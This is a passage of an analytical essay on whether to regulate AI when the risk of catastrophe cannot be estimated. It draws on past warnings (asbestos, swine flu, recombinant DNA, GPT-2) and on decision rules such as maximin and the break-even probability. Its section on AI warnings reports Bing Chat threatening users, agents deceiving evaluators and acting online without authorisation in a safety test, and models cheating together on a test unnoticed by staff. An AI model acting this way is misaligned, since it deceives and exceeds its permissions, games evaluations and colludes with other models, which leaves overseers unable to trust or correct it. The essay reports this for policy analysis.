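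This dispute hardly matters for the approval rule. A $10 trillion catastrophe would leave most people alive to record it, so Q is close to 1 and the correction nearly disappears. The effect could matter for a permanent loss of control that killed everyone. But Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards, and they say deep history is generally of little use for estimating man-made ones. A few years of experience with advanced AI would be too short a record for such an estimate even if it were unbiased.

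### Whether the published evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence on AI is biased as well as thin, so a government that waits for published proof will systematically neglect some risks. One source of bias is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could cite in court.

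Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the same model may still associate that group with less favourable words. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mostly reflected the models' general ability.

Their third concern is industry funding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article that called for strong evidence before any far-reaching regulation of AI. Five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company ties that the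 article did not list.

Casper and colleagues see a precedent in the campaigns against regulating tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies promoted biased science and said it was too early to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" on smoking. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues set these remarks beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

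The wording is similar, but an honest official with no evidence would say much the same thing. By 1965 doctors could also count deaths from smoking, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. But they knew from a chemical theory what to look for, and forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on nothing as precise.

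AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that some publicly warn that their own products could be catastrophic. Cynics call this a way to advertise the products or shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey makes a corporate plot less plausible, but these opinions do not make up for missing evidence about the danger itself.

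Selective disclosure makes an absence of reports weaker evidence about some harms than others. Nobody could hide a $10 trillion catastrophe, but a company could keep quiet about a customer who tried to prepare an attack and failed. Suppose there were a 30% chance of such an attempt each year. If outsiders always heard about it, the chance of three years without a report would be 34%. If they heard about only one attempt in ten, the chance would be 91%, so three years without a report would provide almost no reassurance.

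### Whether the same reasoning would protect any invented catastrophe

Critics reply that arguments of this kind can be used to defend a prediction of any catastrophe, even an invented one. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would believe an unexplained prediction that aliens have an 80% chance of landing on Earth within ten years. Supporters of that prediction could use every argument above. They could say that a short record without landings cannot rule out a rare event, that a fatal landing would leave no witnesses, that governments may be hiding the evidence, and that businesses that benefit from public calm fund much of the research.

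Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They say that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known case for expecting AI catastrophe, does not provide the evidence needed to support the claim in its title.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can justify a number for the risk of human extinction by AI, though they do not say the risk is zero. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers (the reference class). Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also have no reliable theory from which to calculate the risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) draws a similar contrast with medicines and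 workplace safety, where regulators know which harms to look for and have established models of how often they happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters are guessing when they have neither a reference class nor a theory. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Track records cannot show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse.

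Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to publish forecasts about the next year or two, but it is less persuasive for extinction, because being right about next year's models does not show that someone can estimate the probability of a very rare event.

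Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay identifies a weakness in this conclusion by asking how they can be confident of it if nobody can estimate the risk. To the charge that they examine only the reasons why forecasts might be too high, they answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it does not make a catastrophe less likely.

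Casper and colleagues have established that published evidence is not a fair sample of what is happening, and that a government should not treat gaps in it as reassurance. They have not shown that the missing evidence would be alarming. They use the gaps mainly to argue for rules that make developers produce evidence, and they accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor have established that a government cannot defend a restriction by citing somebody's estimate of the probability of extinction, but they have not shown that the true probability is small.

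Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less strongly to the biology claim than to extinction. Past epidemics and attacks provide at least a partial reference class, and they call the risk of bioweapons real, although they see it as no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Unlike the alien landing, the biology claim also has consequences that people can check before any catastrophe, for instance in further laboratory trials.

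## Comparing the warning with earlier ones

When there is little direct evidence about a danger, people often argue from history. Supporters of precaution cite asbestos, and opponents cite scares that proved unfounded. It is better to count both missed alarms, where governments failed to regulate a harm that occurred, and false alarms, where they regulated a harm that would not have occurred. It also helps to ask how much damage each error did and how the cases were chosen.

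The cost of each kind of error matters as much as how often past warnings were right or wrong. On the invented figures for the approval rule, having the rule in place when it is needed is worth $2 trillion on average (20% of $10 trillion), as much as a needless rule would cost over 200 years. When missing a real risk costs that much more than regulating a false one, a government could be wrong most of the time and still come out ahead. If the two errors cost about the same, it would need to be right much more often.

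Some outcomes also leave few traces. If a government acts on a true warning and prevents the harm, the result looks like a false alarm. People soon forget mistaken warnings that nobody acted on. Historians therefore have many disasters to study and few clear successes.

### Missed alarms

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured the people who breathed it. Under the microscope, the particles had a "sharp glass-like jagged nature". The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later, according to the first volume of the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings" (2001). The United States took 126 years to act on Deane's warning, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, which attributes part of the later delay to industry groups that tried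 to discredit the research.

A gap of a century somewhat overstates the mistake, because Deane was warning about dust in factories, and Britain introduced dust controls for some asbestos work in 1931. But *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter of the 2001 volume, quotes Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote as early as 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease "were badly missed".

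It is fairer to measure the delay from around 1965, when scientists understood the link between asbestos and cancer well. The Netherlands banned asbestos 28 years later, in 1993. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle*, a campaign group's summary of the chapter, quotes a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared the country some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs.

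One general reason for such delays, according to the European Environment Agency, is that preventive measures usually have tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing is spread out and comes later.

However, the agency's collection cannot show how often warnings are right. All the cases in the first volume were missed alarms. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Anyone who looks back from a known disaster will probably find somebody who warned of it, but will not come across the people who warned of disasters that never happened.

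### False alarms

In the second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation, most of them from a handful of publications critical of health and environmental scares.

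They then checked each case against recent reviews by international bodies, or by national agencies and academic journals where no international review existed. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. The cases fell into six groups.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
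|---|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required a cancer label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not appear to matter in humans. The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned with the same force.

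Of the responses to earlier warnings, the one to swine flu did the most damage. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one of them died. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The government had spent roughly $100 million directly, and lawsuits probably cost it about as much again.

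One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never really discussed the idea. A few members thought distribution would take too long. The precaution in this case was to vaccinate people, which could not be undone, so the episode doesn't fit the usual picture of precaution as waiting.

Food irradiation is closer to the approval rule, since regulators withheld permission. The US Food and Drug Administration approved no further uses from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. Hansen and Tickner think consumers lost little, because better hygiene could also make food safer. They report an official estimate that irradiating 10% of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year.

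Only 4 of the 88 cases, or 5%, met the test for a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner set that test themselves. It is hard to prove that something is harmless, and they note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the share of false alarms would rise to 41%, though regulators may not have acted in all of those cases.

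In 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to an earlier version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He argued that its criteria let uncertain risks count as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it.

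The definition also leaves out the harm a scare can do even when it leads to no regulation. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health agencies kept recommending it.

More importantly, the 88 cases are complaints about precaution, so neither 5% nor 41% measures how often precaution fails. Measuring that would require a sample of all precautionary rules, including those nobody complained about. Hansen and Tickner have shown that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but this doesn't establish their broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards.

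### A precaution that scientists undid

The list of 88 omits one plausible false alarm. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, and some biologists worried that, because related strains live in the human gut, an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer.

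In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments the group found most worrying. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety measures that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous.

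The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some work, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England because it lacked a laboratory at home that met the requirements.

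Scientists then tested whether the danger was real. In one set of experiments, published in 1979, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. NIH relaxed the guidelines from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. In 1982, eight years after the pause, American regulators approved human insulin made with the technique.

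Several things made the precaution easy to undo. The guidelines were conditions on research grants. Congress considered turning them into law but never did, so NIH could revise them on its committee's advice. By contrast, American export controls on encryption, which officials justified as protecting national security, took decades to loosen. The biologists who had to follow the guidelines also wanted them relaxed, and they had the skills to test whether the danger was real.

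Relaxing the rules also produced evidence. While containment was strict, nobody could be sure whether outbreaks were absent because of the containment or because the work was harmless. Laboratories then worked for years under weaker containment without causing an outbreak, which made it much more likely that the work was harmless.

Critics of Asilomar point out that the organisers left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and that scientists were largely judging their own field. It is also an imperfect model for AI. The biologists feared accidents in laboratories whose staff were willing to cooperate, whereas the approval rule is meant to stop deliberate attackers and would bind competing companies. A useful similarity is that both forms of restraint can be reversed, since a developer who has held back a model's weights can still publish them later.

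### What two precautions may have cost

A precaution that is easy to lift can still do harm while it lasts. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, during a period of caution about modified crops. That caution also delayed the approval of such crops in Europe, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the delays.

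In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India's delay in approving the rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. In their model, a government facing an uncertain and irreversible decision waits until the benefits exceed the costs by a sufficient margin. They calculated that, given the rice's health benefits, the delay made sense only if the government believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year.

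The $199 million is an inference about what officials must have believed and does not show whether they were right. The health figure depends on the rice having been ready and held back by the lack of approval. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this and argue that the rice was late because it performed poorly in Philippine test plots. The first version also contained so little beta-carotene that researchers produced a new one in 2005, with up to 23 times as much.

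If breeders would have needed half the decade anyway, and the losses were evenly spread, caution still accounts for about 700,000 lost years of healthy life. Supporters of the rice can also argue that breeding was slow partly because regulators restricted field trials. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in April 2024.

The second estimate concerns Japan, which shut down all its nuclear power stations after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Power companies burned fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that people used less energy because of the higher prices and that more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the price increase had caused more deaths than the accident.

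This comparison assumes, among other things, that the price rise was unconnected with anything else that affected deaths. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, Neidell and colleagues also scaled their results up to the whole country to conclude that the extra deaths would probably overtake those from the accident within four years. They attributed 1,232 deaths, about 90% of the accident's toll, to the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, and a projected 130 to radiation.

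The calculation also leaves out the main purpose of the shutdown, to reduce the chance of another accident. But it counts only deaths caused by higher prices and omits any caused by air pollution from the extra fossil fuel. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still links higher prices to deaths in the cold but no longer compares them with the accident. The link between prices and deaths seems more secure than the comparison. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka similarly found that Japan's campaigns to save electricity raised deaths on very hot days.

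The OECD asks whether avoiding nuclear energy is still the precautionary choice "or rather the opposite", given what people now know about climate change.

Both cases complicate the European Environment Agency's point about visible and hidden costs. A nuclear accident is highly visible, but nobody can identify the person who died because heating was too expensive, or the child who would have eaten a rice that was never sold. Most of the approval rule's costs would be hidden in the same way.

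### The record of AI warnings

AI has a shorter record of warnings. One of the best known came from a company, OpenAI, when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of about the same size.

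GPT-2 did no known serious harm, and many people have since mocked OpenAI's caution. But the warning was about this kind of technology as well as GPT-2, and propagandists and fraudsters later used stronger models. The warning was probably wrong about GPT-2 but right about its successors. The mistake also did little harm, because the delay lasted nine months and OpenAI could end it at any time.

Warnings about hacking have proved more accurate. Researchers had predicted for years that AI would make attacks on computers cheaper and faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into a few of them.

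AI has also greatly increased the number of software flaws that people find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

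Some forecasters predicted this. In February, Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reported that an international association of security teams considered 70,000 to 100,000 flaws a realistic range. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a forecast of about 66,000, which proved much too low. The same article attributes part of the rise to better record-keeping, including the late entry of old flaws.

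A flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it, and finding it gives the software's owner a chance to fix it. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%.

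This percentage offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws could rise by half even as the exploited share falls. If the share stays at 1.4% and the total passes 100,000, attackers will have exploited about 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with about 900 in 2025, at 1.9% of that year's total. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not divide one count by the other, because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without increasing the number exploited.

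Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also points to more exploitation. By Google's narrower count, attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in The Record. Google's researchers found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study software fixes and attack anyone who had not yet installed them. The warning was right that damage would grow, but the damage has grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

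A warning about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also began to come true in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice models cheating together on a test. Parekh reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

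These incidents provide better evidence than any earlier argument did that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and that developers can be slow to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, drew a stronger conclusion in a letter to the US Senate coordinated with 19 other organisations. It wrote that the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts should make it clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents make such risks more plausible, but an agent breaking a rule before being stopped does not show that agents could become impossible to stop.

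Nobody has recorded any of the worst feared harms: a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help, an AI-assisted cyberattack that killed people on a large scale, or a permanent loss of human control over an AI system. The approval rule is aimed at biological attacks, and the hacking record is only indirect evidence about those. Hackers can try again within minutes and need no laboratory, so one would expect AI to help them sooner than it helps biological attackers.

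### What separated good warnings from bad ones

The most useful difference between the good and bad warnings is probably whether the evidence grew stronger after somebody raised the alarm. The case against asbestos grew stronger for decades, as doctors linked the dust first to lung disease and then to cancer. The cases against saccharin and recombinant DNA grew weaker when scientists studied how the harm would happen. The evidence on swine flu was weakening before the vaccinations began. British researchers had infected six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

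The warnings about hacking and misbehaving agents do well by this test. The biology claim has a mixed record, because the evidence has grown stronger for written tasks but not yet for laboratory work.

Good warnings also tended to start from harm to people. Deane reported on injured workers, whereas the saccharin warning relied on rat studies and the swine flu warning on theories about how often epidemics return. The ozone warning is an important exception, since it relied on chemical theory and was right. The biologists' 1974 letter also relied on theory, but it seems to have been wrong. A government that ignored every warning based on theory would have ignored the ozone warning as well as the 1974 letter.

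How officials handled disagreement may matter too. Hansen and Tickner think the swine flu and saccharin cases show the danger of presenting a consensus that does not exist. But they found few parallels among their four false alarms, and concluded that each risk is different.

There are too few cases to support firm rules. Even if a feature were missing from all four accepted false alarms, up to 53% of false alarms in general could still have it, by the same formula that applies to years without a catastrophe. Anyone who compares enough features after learning how the cases ended will also find one that happens to separate them by outcome. Most of the cases concern chemicals, foods and diseases, and none involves a general-purpose tool that an attacker could download. The cases suggest questions to ask about the biology claim, but they cannot be used to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

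## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unreliable

Neither the short record without a catastrophe nor the history of earlier warnings gives a reliable yearly probability of the harm that the approval rule is meant to prevent. A government must still adopt or reject the rule. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several methods for deciding without a reliable probability, but these methods can give opposite answers from the same figures.

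### The break-even probability

The standard method compares expected values. An analyst multiplies each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and prefers the option with the best total. Let p be the yearly chance of catastrophe without the approval rule, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the rule removes, and B the rule's yearly cost. Without the rule, society loses pL a year on average. With the rule, it loses (1 − r)pL on average from catastrophes that happen anyway, plus B. The rule is worth having if rpL is greater than B, and the two are equal at the break-even probability:

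p* = B / (r × L)

On the invented figures, this is $10 billion / (0.2 × $10 trillion), or 0.5% a year.

Officials who cannot estimate p may still be able to say whether it is above or below 0.5%. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, recommends this approach when uncertainty is "bounded", meaning that people know the range but not where in it the true value lies. (Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty in the narrow sense.) If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they can't assign probabilities within that range. Similarly, a government should adopt the approval rule if every credible estimate of the yearly risk is between 1% and 4%, and reject it if they are all between 0.01% and 0.1%. The decision is difficult when the range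 includes 0.5%, as it probably does given how little the laboratory trials have settled.

The break-even probability also depends on the other figures. It would rise to 5% if the rule removed only 2% of the risk, for instance because similar models were already in circulation. It would fall to 0.05% if the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Two people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about the rule, because they estimate the other figures differently.

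Some economists deny that unreliable probabilities pose a special problem. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, an official who accepts the other figures but rejects the approval rule is acting as if the yearly chance were below 0.5%. Sunstein replies that one could also calculate probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that no one would learn the real odds that way. The implied figure is still a useful check, because the official can ask whether there is any reason to believe the chance is that low. But the official can't use the figure to justify the decision, because it was derived from that decision.

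### Planning for the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave an example in 2006. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B seems the sensible choice.

Nobody could always follow maximin, since almost any action could end in death. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people choosing must have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face possible outcomes under the other options that they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were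 reasonable candidates for the rule.

The approval rule meets the condition about probabilities, and most people would find a $10 trillion catastrophe hard to accept. It is much less clear that they care little about the gains, because the $10 billion a year, though small beside the catastrophe, represents research and products that people want. Writing about AI in general, Sunstein warns that a society that eliminated all the worst cases would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also notes that Gardiner's version risks being trivial, because nobody needs a special principle to justify a precaution that sacrifices nothing anyone values.

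A more basic problem is that the approval rule removes only 20% of the risk, so the catastrophe could still happen with the rule in force. Society would then lose $10 trillion on top of the $10 billion cost of the rule. The worst outcome is therefore worse with the rule than without it, so strict maximin rejects the rule. Maximin can support a precaution that makes the worst outcome impossible, but it does not count any smaller reduction in probability as a benefit.

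A supporter could fix this by comparing average results at the highest probability that anyone finds credible, a method called gamma-maximin. Suppose the credible range is zero to 2% a year. At 2%, society loses an average of $200 billion a year without the rule and $170 billion with it, including the rule's cost, so the rule is the better choice. Under this method, the same is true whenever the top of the range is above the break-even probability.

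Minimax regret is slightly less pessimistic. It compares how much each option could cost if it proved to be the wrong choice. If the true risk is zero, the regulation wastes $10 billion a year. If the true risk is 2%, going without the regulation forgoes $40 billion of protection and saves $10 billion, a net loss of $30 billion. Minimax regret therefore also favors the regulation, but only when the top of the range exceeds 1%, twice the break-even figure. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both methods among the formal versions of precaution. Both give great influence to whoever sets the top of the range, who may simply be the most alarmed expert consulted.

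In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". When people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign it a probability, officials should use the cheapest effective means to leave a wide margin of safety against the worst case. He has since been more explicit about the limits, writing in *Maximin* (2020) that eliminating worst cases is generally a bad idea for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being. His 2024 essay makes the decision depend on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on how much people lose by avoiding it. A technology that might bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million should go ahead, although maximin would ban it.

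This amounts to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It works well for lopsided cases like that one, but less well for the approval rule, where both the possible loss and the certain cost are large. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single formula captures what careful people do. It offers a few practices from navigation instead.

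### Ruin and fat tails

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) limit strict precaution to what they call ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. A gambler who loses everything has no money left to win it back with, unlike one who loses only some.

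They argue first that small risks add up. Someone who repeatedly accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. The chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 rounds and 95% after about 30,000. Second, they treat the loss as infinite because ruin is permanent, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. No finite benefit can then outweigh the risk, so they want the people proposing the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

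The biological catastrophe in the example would not count as ruin under Taleb and colleagues' test, because ten trillion dollars is less than a tenth of the world's annual output and humanity would recover. By that test, a government should handle such a risk with ordinary risk management. They take a similar view of nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider limited and fairly well understood. Their argument is relevant to a pandemic that killed everyone or a permanent loss of control over AI.

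Even for those dangers, treating extinction as an infinite harm gives no reason to prefer a 1% chance of it to a 50% chance, because the expected harm is infinite in both cases. If restricting AI also carried some tiny chance of extinction, perhaps because a cure for a natural plague came too late, the expected harm would be infinite with or without the restrictions. Taleb and colleagues reply that people can treat some risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived natural variation for three billion years. But somebody then has to judge which new dangers are plausible, and that judgment can be wrong. Taleb and colleagues' main conclusion was that governments should severely limit genetically modified crops. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that their scenario for global famine ignores biological constraints. The scenario requires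 modified genes to spread into other crops, farmers everywhere to plant the result, and a new disease to wipe it out.

The argument that small risks accumulate does not depend on infinite values. A yearly risk of 0.5% becomes a 39% risk over a century if it stays constant. If people halved it every year, the total would never exceed about 1%. Taleb and colleagues say society must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, but this does not follow if people can reduce the yearly risk fast enough to keep the total low.

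The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem. When people have few data about an unprecedented change, they cannot rule out extreme outcomes, and the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the average loss is infinite.

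Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 trillion loss has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times larger is one-fifth as likely. The $1 trillion loss then adds $10 billion to the average loss, the $10 trillion loss adds $20 billion, the $100 trillion loss adds $40 billion, and the total grows without limit. If each loss ten times larger were only one-hundredth as likely, the additions would be $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, and the total would settle at about $11 billion. Few records are long enough to distinguish these two patterns, because the patterns differ in the likelihood of events that have not happened.

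Critics of the theorem, notably the economist William Nordhaus, objected that it depends on special assumptions about how much people would pay to avoid near-total destruction. Weitzman accepted that this amount has some limit. That makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

His warning about averages is still useful for ordinary decisions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the biological catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The average loss would nearly double, to $19.9 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.25%. An analyst who used only the most likely loss would set the break-even probability about twice as high as it should be.

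### Whether a strong principle forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection is that regulation carries risks too. In *Precautions & nature* he calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent. If nobody may take a step that might cause serious harm, a developer cannot publish a model that could help an attacker, but the government cannot impose an approval rule either, because keeping the model from researchers might delay a vaccine. Doing nothing also carries risks. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, often influenced by those around them.

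Steel gives the best reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), where he requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the reasoning used to justify it does not also count against it. Efficiency requires officials to choose the less costly of the consistent precautions.

To be consistent, officials have to use the same standard of evidence for both dangers. If a scenario is enough to justify the approval rule, then a scenario in which the rule delays a vaccine and millions die is enough to forbid it. To avoid this contradiction, supporters have to raise the standard, for instance by requiring trials that show part of the mechanism. The biology claim meets that standard for written tasks, though not yet for laboratory work. Opponents would then need comparable evidence that restricting open weights could itself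 lead to a catastrophe. An ordinary cost, even $10 billion a year, would not make the rule inconsistent, although it could mean the rule is not worth adopting.

Steel's test therefore answers the objection that precaution always defeats itself, but it does not determine how much a government should spend. If a cheap, weak precaution and an expensive, strong one both pass, officials need another reason to choose between them.

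### The impossibility results

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, attacks the principle more formally, proving two theorems which show that no version of it can satisfy a set of conditions that, he argues, any reasonable decision rule should meet. Under the version central to his argument, people should prefer the act less likely to cause a fatal outcome, as long as the fatal outcomes are equally bad. The conditions include ranking options consistently, ranking one option at least as high as another if it is at least as good whatever happens, and allowing some trade-off between the likelihood of a fatal outcome and other goods.

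The trade-off condition is the easiest to see in the example. Suppose that spending $10 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which is worth $10 on average. Anyone who gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe has to spend the money, so rejecting the price as too high means giving up strict priority. Stefánsson (2018) proves similar results for two other formulations of the principle in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, and likewise finds it hard to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods.

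The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem disputes whether the theorems apply. In the exchange that ended with *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he objected that three of Peterson's premises require the decision-maker to know every possible state of the world, which people who are ignorant of some possible outcomes do not. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the proof and that each objection to its scope and assumptions could be met.

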